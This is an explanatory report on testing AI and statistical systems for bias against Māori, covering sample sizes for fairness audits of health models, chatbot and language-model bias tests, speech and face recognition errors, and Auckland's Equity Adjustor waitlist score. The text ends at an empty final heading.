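The audit doesn't say how many Māori patients died in intensive care, but its percentages allow an estimate. About 23 of the 100 patients were Māori, and a ratio near 0.82 implies about 4 Māori deaths, compared with 16 deaths among the other 77 patients. These counts are approximations. They give

(4 ÷ 23) ÷ (16 ÷ 77) = 0.84.

Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error for a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

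standard error = √(1/4 − 1/23 + 1/16 − 1/77) = 0.51.

Multiplying and dividing 0.84 by e^(1.96 × 0.51) gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.3. Māori patients could have had anywhere from about a third of the other patients' risk of death to more than twice that risk. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the Māori deaths term, 1/4. With one more Māori death the ratio would have been 1.05, and with one fewer it would have been 0.63, which would have counted as bias in the audit.

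The published percentages fit a total of 94 patients better than 100, perhaps because some patients had no recorded ethnicity. With 4 deaths among 22 Māori patients and 16 among 72 others, the ratio matches the published 0.82, and the interval is almost the same as the published one.

The results for smaller groups are weaker still. The audit gives a ratio of 0.65 for Māori women in intensive care, which matches one death among seven women. With no deaths the ratio would have been 0, and with two it would have been about 1.3 or higher, so no number of deaths among the seven women could have produced a passing ratio.

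*Incidence and outcomes of critical illness in Indigenous peoples* gives a better estimate of the risk. It combined eight studies and found that Indigenous patients were 1.14 times as likely as others to die in intensive care (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.34). The results varied a lot between studies, so the figure may not hold for Māori. For Māori obstetric patients, the review could report only a ratio of 1.16 (0.32 to 4.26), which is no more informative than the audit's.

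### How many Māori cases a test needs

For the true positive rate, only patients who had the outcome count. A hospital with 5,000 Māori patients and 20 Māori deaths has a sample of 20 for testing how well a model identifies patients who will die. The number of Māori cases needed for a reasonable test is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the true positive rate for Māori, p₂ is the rate for others, and k is the number of other cases for each Māori case. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size. If the model finds 80% of the other cases, the requirements are:

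| Gap to detect | Māori cases, equal groups | Māori cases, seven times as many others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (80% and 60%) | 78 | 52 |
| 10 points (80% and 70%) | 290 | 183 |
| 5 points (80% and 75%) | 1,090 | 660 |

Extra non-Māori cases help, but even with an unlimited number of them, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 165 Māori cases.

The general practice data, with 182 harmed Māori patients and almost seven times as many harmed Europeans, are just large enough to detect a 10-point gap. Only about 57 Māori patients had preventable harm, so a test of the preventable-harm model would probably miss any gap smaller than about 19 points. To detect a 10-point gap among intensive care patients, researchers would need records of more than 1,000 Māori patients instead of 23.

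### Larger tests of health models

*Predicting the risk of diabetes complications using machine learning* (Nghiem, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) used far more data. It drew on the IDI to predict heart disease and stroke over three years among 74,600 people aged 30 to 74 with diabetes. Of these, 12,800 were Māori, of whom 640 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. It compared five types of model and measured statistical discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has an event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. XGBoost did best, with an AUC of 0.76 for Māori and 0.74 for everyone.

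When the researchers applied the model to 2016–2018, the AUC for Māori fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while the overall AUC fell less, to 0.73. This could be an early sign that the model's performance declines faster for Māori. But the researchers kept only a fifth of the people for testing, which would include about 128 of the 640 Māori events. If so, the original AUC for Māori could have been anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.81, and the fall may be due to chance. The published results have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell.

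In the study, a model trained on everyone had an AUC for Māori 0.04 higher than one trained only on Māori. A small group can therefore benefit from other people's data, provided that researchers still test the model separately on that group. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks people, so it doesn't show whether the model is calibrated for Māori. The study also left out anyone who wasn't in the 2013 Census, whose outcomes may be the hardest to predict.

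New Zealand's main heart-risk equation, PREDICT, was developed from a much larger dataset. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, its developers linked GP heart checks covering about a third of the population to records of medicines and hospital admissions. In *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*, Australian experts compared existing equations, and PREDICT met seven of their eight criteria, more than any other. It had not been tested in a population similar to Australia's, and Australia now uses a recalibrated version. PREDICT's data exclude people who never had a heart check, so its accuracy for Māori without a regular GP is less certain.

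Researchers who have no blood pressure or cholesterol readings use different national equations. *Multimorbidity and cardiovascular prevention in primary care* uses an updated version, with separate equations by sex and ethnicity, and describes them as better at estimating risk for Māori. It cites unpublished work for the equations and gives no accuracy figures with that claim, so an assessor should ask the developers for observed and predicted risk among Māori before relying on the equations.

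Tests of lung cancer models are at an earlier stage. The Health Research Council's *Lung cancer screening* (2021) records a five-year grant of about $1.9 million to find out whether a risk model called PLCOm2012 needs an extra weight for Māori. The study's entry in a trials register, ANZCTR's *Lung cancer screening*, describes comparing Māori and European participants aged 50 to 74, but no accuracy results appear to be public yet. In *Evaluating Primary Care Practice’s LCS Smoking History Accuracy for Maori Patients* (2025), another team compared primary care records for 1,033 Māori to check the smoking histories that such models depend on. This work could influence practice because, according to *Projecting the future burden of lung cancer in Aotearoa New Zealand*, officials are still designing a national screening programme.

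For *Perceptions Toward Using Artificial Intelligence and Technology for Asthma Attack Risk Prediction*, Jayamini, Mirza and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Māori with asthma. Most were interested in technology that could help them manage their asthma, but some didn't trust AI, and some wanted to hear about it face to face from another Māori person. The interviews can help designers decide what to build, but they don't test whether any model accurately predicts Māori patients' attacks.

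### A study designed to include enough Māori

Maze, Williman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, planned for the small-sample problem before collecting data. They wanted the test to be equally informative for Māori, Pacific people and everyone else. At 11 hospitals they therefore reviewed the notes of every eligible Māori and Pacific patient, but only every second patient from other groups. Of the 2,319 admissions in the final sample, 582 were Māori. The researchers then tested four existing scores for predicting death and published an interval for each group:

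| Score | AUC for Māori (95% interval) | AUC for non-Māori, non-Pacific (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality | 0.82 (0.75–0.88) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| CURB-65 | 0.83 (0.69–0.92) | 0.86 (0.80–0.91) |
| PRIEST, modified | 0.85 (0.79–0.90) | 0.83 (0.78–0.87) |
| VACO | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 0.83 (0.77–0.87) |

Maze and colleagues concluded that the first three scores were accurate for Māori, and noted that the groups' intervals overlapped. The scores rank Māori patients well, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. For 4C Mortality the difference is 0.08, with a range of about 0.01 to 0.15 by a rough calculation from the published intervals. One such result among four scores could be due to chance, and PRIEST was slightly better for Māori. A hospital choosing between 4C Mortality and PRIEST would still have some reason to prefer PRIEST.

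Even this study had fewer deaths than it needed. The researchers expected about 250 but recorded 146, because Covid-19 had become less deadly. The same change made some scores badly calibrated. The 4C score predicted that 15.5% of patients would die, but 6.3% did. A hospital therefore needs *external validation*, a test on people from a different place or time than those used to build the model. The repeated splits in the 2022 audit can't replace external validation, because the training and test patients all came from the same clinics or the same intensive care unit.

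### Getting more from the same patients

Oversampling, as Maze and colleagues did, can help even when there is no money for a larger study. If the GPs reading those 9,076 records had chosen half of them from Māori patients, they would have found about 620 harmed Māori patients instead of 182, assuming the same rates of harm. With true positive rates of about 70% for Māori and 80% for others, the margin of error for the gap would have shrunk from about 7 percentage points to under 5. The researchers would then have had to weight the results to match the real population before reporting an overall rate of harm.

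A single hospital can also pool several years of records. The hypothetical hospital has 240 Māori patients a year who need home visits, enough to detect a 10-point gap in true positive rates. Because it has fewer than three non-Māori cases for each Māori case, detecting a five-point gap would take about 780 Māori cases, or a little over three years of records. If the hospital replaces the model or changes how it records returns in that time, the pooled figure will mix different systems, so the analysts should also look at each year separately. Hospitals that use the same model could get an answer sooner by combining their Māori patients' records, provided they check that the results are similar across hospitals.

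Every group's result needs an interval, even when the difference is not statistically significant. Leitch, Zeng and colleagues studied whether GPs acted on computer alerts about dangerous prescriptions in *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice*. Of the 1,611 alerts, 241 were for Māori patients. The adjusted odds that a GP acted on an alert for a Māori patient were 0.88 times the odds for a European patient, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.22. GPs acted on 49% of the alerts for Europeans, so the true figure for comparable Māori patients could be from about 38% to 54%. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A manager who read only that there was "no evidence of a difference" could overlook a shortfall as large as 11 points.

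To claim that a model works equally well for Māori, a hospital should first decide how large a gap it would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. This takes more data than detecting a fault of the same size. If the limit is five points, the model finds 80% of cases in both groups, and there are seven times as many non-Māori cases, the hospital would need about 770 Māori cases for an 80% chance of showing this. With fewer cases, it often won't yet know whether the gap is within the limit. It could reasonably keep using the model to offer home visits while it collects more data, but it shouldn't use it to turn anyone away.

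## Testing language, speech and face recognition systems

A hospital can count the Māori patients its model missed because each patient either needed a visit or didn't. A chatbot's answers to patients' questions can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, because many different answers to one question can be acceptable. A bad answer might contain unsafe advice, a stereotype or just a colder tone. Assessors therefore have to compare the answers with one another, or with an answer experts agreed on beforehand. Speech and face recognition do have right answers (the words spoken or the person pictured), but an overall error rate can hide how badly a system works for Māori.

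### Facts about a group and guesses about a person

The baseline helps to separate facts from stereotypes in a chatbot's answers. A chatbot is accurate when it reports that Māori are over-represented in prison, at 52% of prisoners, but it is wrong to apply that figure to an individual. Even if New Zealand had 11,000 prisoners, 52% of them would be about 5,700 people, or 0.6% of the Māori population. A chatbot that warns an employer that a Māori applicant may have been in prison treats the share of prisoners who are Māori as if it were the share of Māori who are in prison. The first share is about 85 times the second.

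Another error is to attribute the higher imprisonment rate of Māori to their character. No figure in the baseline supports this explanation, and it leaves out the evidence that police prosecute Māori more often than comparable Europeans.

A baseline can also show when a system exaggerates. Suppose 15% of Māori workers are labourers, but 40% of the Māori characters in a chatbot's stories are. That is about 2.7 times the real share. Stories with a 15% share would match the workforce, but a publisher of school books might still want more Māori doctors in them. Before reading any stories, the tester has to decide whether to judge them against the workforce or against a goal like the publisher's.

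### Paired prompts

The most direct test of a chatbot uses paired prompts. The tester writes a realistic question, copies it with only a name or stated ethnicity changed, and compares the answers. A single pair proves very little, because most chatbots vary their answers even to an identical question.

Suppose a tester writes 400 questions from men with various symptoms and sends each one twice, signed "Oliver" and then "Nikau", a Māori name. The tester records whether the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor that day:

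| Same-day visit recommended to | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both men | 250 |
| Neither man | 70 |
| Oliver only | 52 |
| Nikau only | 28 |

The gap is (52 − 28) ÷ 400 = 6 percentage points in Oliver's favour. Its standard error is

√(52 + 28 − 24² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 2.2 points,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Sending one question 400 times could produce an equally narrow interval, but the result would apply only to that question. The tester should also compare Oliver with another common European name. If Oliver and Jack differ by 6 points too, the gap for Nikau may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

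Advice is the easiest part of an answer to score, because clinicians can specify in advance what a safe answer must contain. To assess tone, raters should read the answers with the names removed and note, for example, whether the chatbot asks only one of the men about his drinking. If the chatbot makes a decision, such as accepting or rejecting a tenancy application, the tester can use ordinary selection rates and error rates.

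Names and stated ethnicities test different things. A name can also suggest a person's age or class, so testers need several names from each group. A chatbot may pass a name-based test only because nothing in its training data linked the name to Māori. Many Māori have English names, so a test based on names alone is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats them once they mention that they are Māori.

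### A health question with two right answers

A man who writes that his chest has felt tight all morning and the pain is spreading down his arm needs an ambulance whatever his ethnicity. If a system is given two versions of his message that differ only in his ethnicity, any difference between its answers is a fault.

Now suppose a healthy 35-year-old man asks whether he should book a heart check. National guidance from 2018 starts these checks at 30 for Māori men and at 45 for most other men without known risk factors, because heart disease tends to develop earlier in Māori. The right answer depends on what he has told the chatbot:

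| What the man says about himself | Good answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about ethnicity | The starting age depends on ethnicity; here are both ages |
| His name is Nikau, or Oliver | The same answer, with no guess from the name |
| He is Māori | He is due for a check now |
| He is European and has no risk factors | He can wait until 45 |

A tester who only counted differences would fail a chatbot that gave both men the correct advice and pass one that told everyone to wait until 45, even though the Māori man could then miss ten years of treatment. Clinicians therefore have to write the expected answer for every version of the question before the test, and record which guidance they used, because the starting ages may change.

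### Word embeddings and GPT-2

The first New Zealand studies looked at what language models had absorbed from their training text. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), one of the methods reviewed by Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, can check whether names from one group are closer than names from another to, say, pleasant words. For each name the tester calculates

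d = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words,

then adds up d for the Māori names and subtracts the total for the Pākehā names. If Nikau scores 0.20 for pleasant words and 0.30 for unpleasant ones, d is −0.10. If Oliver scores 0.28 and 0.22, d is 0.06. The result is −0.10 − 0.06 = −0.16, so Nikau is closer to the unpleasant words.

In their 2022 health audit, Yogarajan and colleagues used WEAT on GPs' consultation notes. They reported unintentional bias from the ready-made language models used to turn the notes into numbers. This is a useful early warning for anyone building a health model from clinical text. But choosing different test words can change the WEAT score, and a model trained to predict harm may not use the association WEAT measures. Only testing the model's predictions would show whether the bias affects patients.

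In *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and Gouk (2023) published two completions by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt "Two brown Māori men" produced a story that ended in the men's arrest, partly for driving without insurance, which is not an offence in New Zealand. The prompt "Two white kiwi men" produced a description of a people who hunt, gather and help their community.

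The contrast is ugly, but the prompts don't isolate the effect of naming Māori, because they change the colour as well as the group, and "kiwi" is an informal word for any New Zealander, including Māori. The example gives only one completion of each prompt, so it shows that GPT-2 could produce the stereotype but not how often it did.

### Why three annotators could not agree

To measure how often a language model's completions are biased, researchers need many completions and a reliable way to label them. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) made prompts by combining ten phrases, such as "was known for" and "worked as", with ten descriptions of Māori, Pacific and European people. They spelled "Māori" both with and without the macron (the line over the ā) because people type it both ways. GPT-2 generated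 285 texts from these prompts, and three annotators, one of them Māori, labelled each text's portrayal of the person as positive, negative, neutral or unclear.

All three annotators agreed on only 96 texts, about a third. One text they disagreed about described a Pākehā person as very nice and then mentioned that the family had been in contact with the police. Three people choosing at random among four labels would all agree about 6% of the time, so the annotators agreed much more often than chance, but not often enough to create a benchmark.

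Among the texts they agreed on, positive ones outnumbered negative ones for Māori and Pacific people, while the numbers were similar for Europeans. This doesn't fit the impression left by the two completions. Crime accounted for 25 of the 41 negative texts and came up for every group. Labourers were common among the Māori and Pacific characters, and there were no police or security guards. Yogarajan and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to analyse patterns in the crime references.

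Keeping only the 96 agreed texts would also leave out the subtle cases, which may matter most. All three annotators were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, so a more varied panel might have disagreed even more. A tester could instead keep every label and report separately how Māori and other raters judged each text. If most Māori raters found a text insulting and most others didn't, averaging their ratings would hide that difference.

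### Why American word lists miss Māori

Methods for removing bias from a language model often start from a list of words that name groups. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, developers swap these words in the training text, so that a sentence about a black man also appears as one about a white man. If the list contains "black", "caucasian" and "asian" but not "Māori", every sentence about Māori stays unchanged.

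Other methods work on the embeddings. Developers find a direction, w, that separates the groups on the list, and remove it from each embedding x:

new x = x − (x · w)w, where w has length 1.

Suppose w separates black from white Americans, and a different direction, u, separates Māori from Pākehā. If the two are at right angles, u · w = 0 and the operation leaves the Māori–Pākehā difference unchanged. If they overlap, it removes part of the difference. A model can therefore pass an American test after the operation while its associations with Māori have hardly changed.

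Yogarajan and colleagues suggest word lists for New Zealand, such as "Māori, European, Asian", and include "Hori", an insulting word for Māori. They didn't measure whether these lists reduce bias, and they say researchers need new datasets labelled by experts to measure this. A list also can't cover stereotypes in text that never names the group, such as a story about a family from a town where most people are Māori.

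### A larger test with local words

In *LIBRA*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the labelling by starting from 367,384 New Zealand news articles and broadcast transcripts. They picked out sentences that mentioned a social group and made two altered versions of each, one naming a contrasting group and one with an unrelated word in place of the group's name. Local experts reviewed the results, and the process produced 167,712 test cases. A model shows bias if it consistently rates the original sentence as more or less likely than the version with the contrasting group.

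They also checked whether the models knew local words, because a model's response to a sentence it doesn't understand reveals little about the model's stereotypes. Llama-3, the best on the main New Zealand dataset, matched the official definition for only 7.3% of local words, and the versions of GPT-2 did so for between 1% and 2%. Given the Māori word *karani* (granny), Llama-3 wrote about a model or a car, and GPT-2 wrote about a cup of coffee.

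The headline score combines three measures, each from 0 to 1. L is the model's skill at choosing a relevant word, J is the distance between its ratings of the original and altered sentences, and B is the share of local words it knows. With the weights that Pang and colleagues chose, the formula simplifies to

score = L × B × (2 − J − B).

For Llama-3 this is 0.775 × 0.073 × (2 − 0.034 − 0.073) = 0.107. If its measured bias, J, doubled, the score would barely move, to 0.105. If its vocabulary included twice as many local words, the score would almost double, to 0.206. The score therefore mainly measures vocabulary, and J alone is a better measure of bias. Even J is hard to interpret, because a journalist wrote the original sentence and the altered one was made by substitution, so a model may favour the original simply because it reads better. Pang and colleagues accept that some cases are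 noisy but argue that comparisons between models remain valid.

LIBRA has no separate score for Māori. About 11% of its cases concern race or ethnicity, and 73% concern age. The Llama-3 model it tested is also small and old compared with the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. Current chatbots may well define *karani* correctly, so the vocabulary scores shouldn't be applied to them.

The study does give a good reason to test current models in more than one language. The researchers mapped how BERT, an older Google model, represented sentences, and found separate clusters for English, te reo Māori and a mixture of the two. A model that gives safe advice in English may not do so in te reo Māori or in mixed speech. Fluent speakers could translate the 400 health questions into te reo Māori and the mixed speech that many families use, and clinicians could check whether the answers are as safe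 as the English ones.

### Speech recognition and clinical notes

Developers of speech recognition usually report the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

Suppose a patient speaks 100 words, 90 in English and 10 in te reo Māori, and the system gets 3 of the English words and 9 of the Māori words wrong. The word error rate is 3% for English and 90% for te reo Māori. The overall rate is 12%, which looks tolerable even though the Māori words may be the ones that name the illness.

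Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found a similar problem when they tested eleven modern systems on 2,000 recordings of people mixing English with Yoruba, a West African language. Almost all the systems got more than 97% of the Yoruba words wrong, while recognising English far better. Errors clustered at the points where speakers switched into Yoruba. The figure can't be applied to te reo Māori, which has different sounds and training data, but testers should report results for te reo Māori and English separately and look closely at the points where speakers switch between them.

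Mixing languages can also cause errors that are harder to notice. *CoSE-E* (2026) found more word errors in mixed speech for nearly every system and language pair it tested. When no language was specified, OpenAI's Whisper selected one and translated the rest of the speech into English. A doctor reading a fluent English transcript would have little reason to suspect that it wasn't what the patient said.

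Clinical note-taking tools transcribe a consultation and summarise it for the patient's file, and they can make mistakes at either step. *Mate huka* is Māori for diabetes, but a tool built for English could mistake *mate* for the English word for a friend. Macrons can also change a word's meaning, since *keke* is a cake and *kēkē* is an armpit. A tester should count errors both with and without macron mistakes included, because leaving out a macron is often harmless.

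Researchers have been assembling material for such tests. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) concerns text in both languages, and lists a speech recogniser that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, was developing at the time. Testing a note-taking tool also requires recordings of consultations, which actors could supply without exposing any patient's history. Māori and other speakers would perform the same scripts, and clinicians would check each note for missing, invented or altered facts. The tester could also change only the name in a finished transcript and have the tool summarise it again. If the tool writes that Oliver "could not afford" his tablets but that Nikau "failed to take" them, the fault is in the summarising.

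The baseline is the note a doctor would otherwise have typed. Suppose typed notes leave out 12% of the important facts for Māori patients and 10% for others, while the tool leaves out 6% and 4%. The ratio between the two groups' omission rates rises from 1.2 to 1.5, but Māori patients get much better notes. The clinic should keep the tool and ask its supplier to fix the remaining gap.

### Face recognition in supermarkets

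Foodstuffs North Island, which runs the North Island's New World and Pak'nSave chains, tried live face recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. Cameras in each store compared every shopper with a watchlist of people the store had linked to violence, theft or other harmful behaviour. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people, and 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches.

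The other 534 alerts, which were never confirmed, amount to one for every 423,000 scans and 31% of all alerts. The first figure is reassuring for an ordinary shopper, but the second matters more to a guard who has just received an alert. Foodstuffs now requires a similarity score of 93% to trigger an alert, up from 90% early in the trial. It calls this score an accuracy level, but that doesn't mean 93% of alerts are right. A higher setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the watchlist.

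On 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon was shopping at a New World in Rotorua when staff wrongly told her that the store had banned her as a thief. Solomon said the staff were looking at a picture of another Māori woman in a cap, according to Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024). 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024) reported that she showed identification and tried to reason with them. The supermarket called it a "genuine case of human error", while Solomon told Conchie (2024), in *Supermarket facial recognition trial*, that she felt racially discriminated against. By December 2024 she was pursuing a case at the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024).

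Blaming human error is a weak defence when the system relies on people to catch its mistakes. Data expert Karaitiana Taiuru told the Rotorua Daily Post that staff who check a match often trust the AI over their own judgement, even when the mismatch is obvious. If so, the two checks by trained staff that the stores require protect people less than two independent opinions would.

Nobody knows exactly how many shoppers had a similar experience. *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*, a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre page that reprints an RNZ story, gives nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, two of whom they asked to leave. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, points to 117 alerts in the inquiry report for which checking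 failed or may have failed. But 104 of those have incomplete notes. If alerts with poor notes were wrong about as often as the rest, roughly 30 of the 104 were false, and staff may not have approached all of those people. The number of shoppers wrongly approached is therefore probably well below 117, but it could be several times nine.

The baseline is guards' memory, which stores relied on before the cameras and which also led to mistakes. Sagen quotes the trial's evaluator as saying the technology most likely made false approaches more common, because staff approached more people overall. But the evaluator also estimated that it reduced serious harm by 16%, and the Privacy Commissioner accepted that it was effective and complied with the Privacy Act. A fair comparison for Māori would need the number of wrongful approaches to Māori shoppers before and during the trial, and the records are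 too poor to provide it.

### Accuracy for Māori faces

No published test appears to measure how accurately the system recognises Māori. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) states that overseas developers built the technology without training data for the New Zealand population, so the office can't be completely confident that bias affecting Māori and Pacific people has been dealt with. The inquiry neither found nor ruled out a higher error rate for Māori. Sagen adds that the stores' records don't allow a reliable count of misidentifications by ethnicity.

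Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) relies on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which examined the system's accuracy and demographic bias. The report gives no result for Māori. The company has trained staff to handle misidentifications in line with tikanga (Māori custom), and offers people a Māori-led way to resolve them. These measures may improve the company's response to errors, but they don't reduce the number of errors. The system's watchlist records don't include ethnicity, so the company can't calculate an error rate for Māori from those records alone.

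RNZ (2025) reported that the Privacy Commissioner expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects the accuracy of its facial recognition. This is worth doing but will only partly show whether the system is biased against Māori, because Māori vary widely in skin tone and more than half also name another ethnicity. It also wouldn't show whether moko, the traditional tattoos that some Māori wear on the face, affect the matching.

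Even a system that is equally accurate for everyone could give Māori shoppers more false alerts. Suppose a store's watchlist has 120 Māori and 80 European faces, and the system confuses only people from the same group, once in every 50 million comparisons. An innocent Māori shopper could be mistaken for any of 120 people and an innocent European shopper for any of 80, so the false alert rates are 2.4 and 1.6 per million scans. If staff are quicker to put Māori on the watchlist for the same behaviour, they also raise the risk of a false alert for Māori who have done nothing.

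Researchers could use volunteers to measure the software's part in this. A group of 1,000 Māori volunteers provides 499,500 pairs of different people, as does a group of 1,000 Europeans. Both groups might produce no false matches at the strict setting used in stores, so the researchers should loosen it until about one European pair in 10,000 matches wrongly. This gives around 50 errors to compare with the number among Māori pairs at the same setting. Staff should then judge some of the false matches, mixed with true ones, to show whether they correct the software's errors equally well for both groups.

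More shoppers now encounter face recognition. Bunnings, a hardware chain, uses it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that Woolworths is trying it in two supermarkets after testing four suppliers' systems in an office, and that the company told RNZ it wanted no bias against Māori and Pacific communities. Woolworths should publish the office test results for Māori or, if it didn't measure their errors separately, do so before adding more stores.

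## Deciding whether ethnicity may be an input

Using ethnicity to test a system is different from letting it affect the system's decisions. A supermarket that wants to know whether its cameras misidentify Māori more often has to record the ethnicity of the people it tests them on, but the cameras can match faces without that record. Including ethnicity in a score is far more contentious, as Auckland's public hospitals found when they used it to rank patients waiting for surgery.

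### The Equity Adjustor Score

When a specialist agrees to a non-emergency operation, the patient joins a waiting list with a clinical priority from P1 (urgent) to P4 (routine). The usual target waits in Auckland were 14 days for P1, 42 for P2 and 84 for P3. Booking staff decide whom to call first. The Equity Adjustor Score ranked the list for them, using clinical priority, days waited, ethnicity, the deprivation of the patient's area and whether the patient lived outside Auckland.

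The hospitals had tried simpler methods in 2020. One moved Māori and Pacific patients from priority level P4 to the more urgent P3. Vykopal (2022), in *Proposed pro-equity prioritisation model for planned care*, reports that the long-waiting patients who moved up then went ahead of Māori and Pacific patients already in P3. Another method credited Māori and Pacific patients with 30 extra days of waiting. This changed the order only within a priority level, so it didn't help P4 patients when more urgent cases filled every operating slot.

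The urology department instead gave patients points for each day they waited, with an extra point a day for Māori and Pacific patients. Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021) shows how long patients took to reach 60 points:

| Clinical priority | Standard scoring | With the extra point |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 days | 12 days |
| P2 | 39 days | 34 days |
| P3 | 79 days | 69 days |
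| P4 | 159 days | 129 days |

From 31 October 2022 the hospitals applied a more elaborate version to all their surgical lists. Khokhar (2022), in *Equity Adjustor Implementation Guidelines*, gives the formula:

score = starting score + early days × lower rate + later days × higher rate + (D − 1)/50 × days waited + 20 if the patient lives outside Auckland

D is the deprivation of the patient's area, from 1 (least deprived) to 10. The starting score, the two daily rates and the day on which the higher rate begins all depend on clinical priority and ethnicity, and each department could change them. Khokhar's example is a Māori patient with P2 priority who has waited 436 days and lives outside Auckland in an area where D is 9:

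160 + 35 × 1.6 + 401 × 7 + 8/50 × 436 + 20 = 3,112.8

Waiting accounts for 2,863 of these points, deprivation for 70 and location for 20. Ethnicity has no separate term because it affects the starting score and the daily rates. In general surgery, for instance, P3 patients moved to the higher rate after 90 days if they were Māori or Pacific and after 110 days if they were not. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) found that ethnicity affected scores much more than deprivation or location did. Over a year, living in the most deprived tenth of areas rather than the least deprived added only 66 points, which a patient gaining 7 points a day would get from less than ten days of waiting.

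An analyst and a surgeon chose the initial weights from experience, and colleagues adjusted them after looking at waiting times, but nobody calculated them from data. The Southern health district developed its own tool in the same way and gave one point for being Māori or Pacific but up to three for deprivation. The two teams had the same aim but ranked the two factors in opposite orders, which suggests that the weights depended heavily on who chose them.

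The Auckland developers intended that a less urgent patient would never outrank a more urgent one who had waited equally long, but the urology formula allowed this. After 145 to 160 days, a Māori patient with P3 priority outscored a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific and lived in one of Auckland's least deprived areas. The review panel pointed out that most P1 patients would have been booked by then. But the urology list of February 2021 included a P1 patient from that group who had waited 241 days, so this could have affected a few people. Clinicians could override the order, and staff reportedly looked for such cases.

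### The dispute in 2023

The tool became a national political issue in June 2023, during an election year. Medical and public health experts largely applauded it, but some surgeons objected to its use of ethnicity, according to Newshub's *Indefensible or necessary* (2023). Mike Shepherd, who led Auckland's hospitals, told the Northern Advocate that ethnicity was not the only element in the score. That was true, but within a priority level, ethnicity made more difference than anything except the time a patient had waited.

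RNZ (2024) recalled that Shane Reti, then the opposition's health spokesman, acknowledged long-standing inequities but strongly criticised the tool. He also said that the government had "not been honest" about where hospitals were using it. He had a point, since Northland's health service told the Northern Advocate on 21 June that it was not rolling out the policy, but the later review found that two Northland departments had been using the tool since 12 April. Most of the design papers became public only that September, in Health New Zealand's *Health Equity and Equity Adjustor Tool* (2023), a response to an official information request.

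### Did it shorten waits for Māori?

The 2021 urology report concluded that waits had improved for Māori at every priority level. Its own figures don't support that. They give the average number of days that people still on the list had waited, and "others" are patients who are neither Māori nor Pacific:

| Clinical priority | Māori, May 2020 | Others, May 2020 | Māori, Feb 2021 | Others, Feb 2021 |
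|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30 | 36 | 21 | 68 |
| P2 | 17 | 28 | 68 | 65 |
| P3 | 57 | 60 | 83 | 92 |
| P4 | 103 | 100 | 122 | 119 |

Relative to other patients, Māori patients' position improved a lot in P1 and a little in P3, but worsened in P2. In P4 they were three days behind at both dates. The averages also fluctuated from month to month. For Māori in P4, the average fell from 132 days in June 2020 to 73 in October, so choosing different months would give a different result.

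Vykopal had figures up to June 2022 and was encouraged that average waits for Māori were falling relative to those for other patients, but acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. There was no clear baseline, staff often booked patients in a different order from the tool's, and the hospitals had also started employing navigators to help patients get to their appointments. An average can also hide the people most in need of help. If eight Māori patients wait 60 days and two wait 260 because they can't arrange transport, the average is 100 days, the same as for ten other patients who each wait 100.

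The review panel couldn't determine whether either tool had reduced inequities. One chart that supporters often used showed the longest P4 waits becoming equal across ethnic groups soon after the tool was introduced. But on 1 July 2022 Auckland had only 35 P4 patients across all its departments, so the figure for each ethnic group was probably based on a handful of people. The panel found no evidence of harm to other patients, but nobody had collected data on harm, so this is only mildly reassuring. Auckland could have learned much more by introducing the tool in some departments a few months before others and comparing the changes in waiting times.

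### Why the hospitals stopped using it

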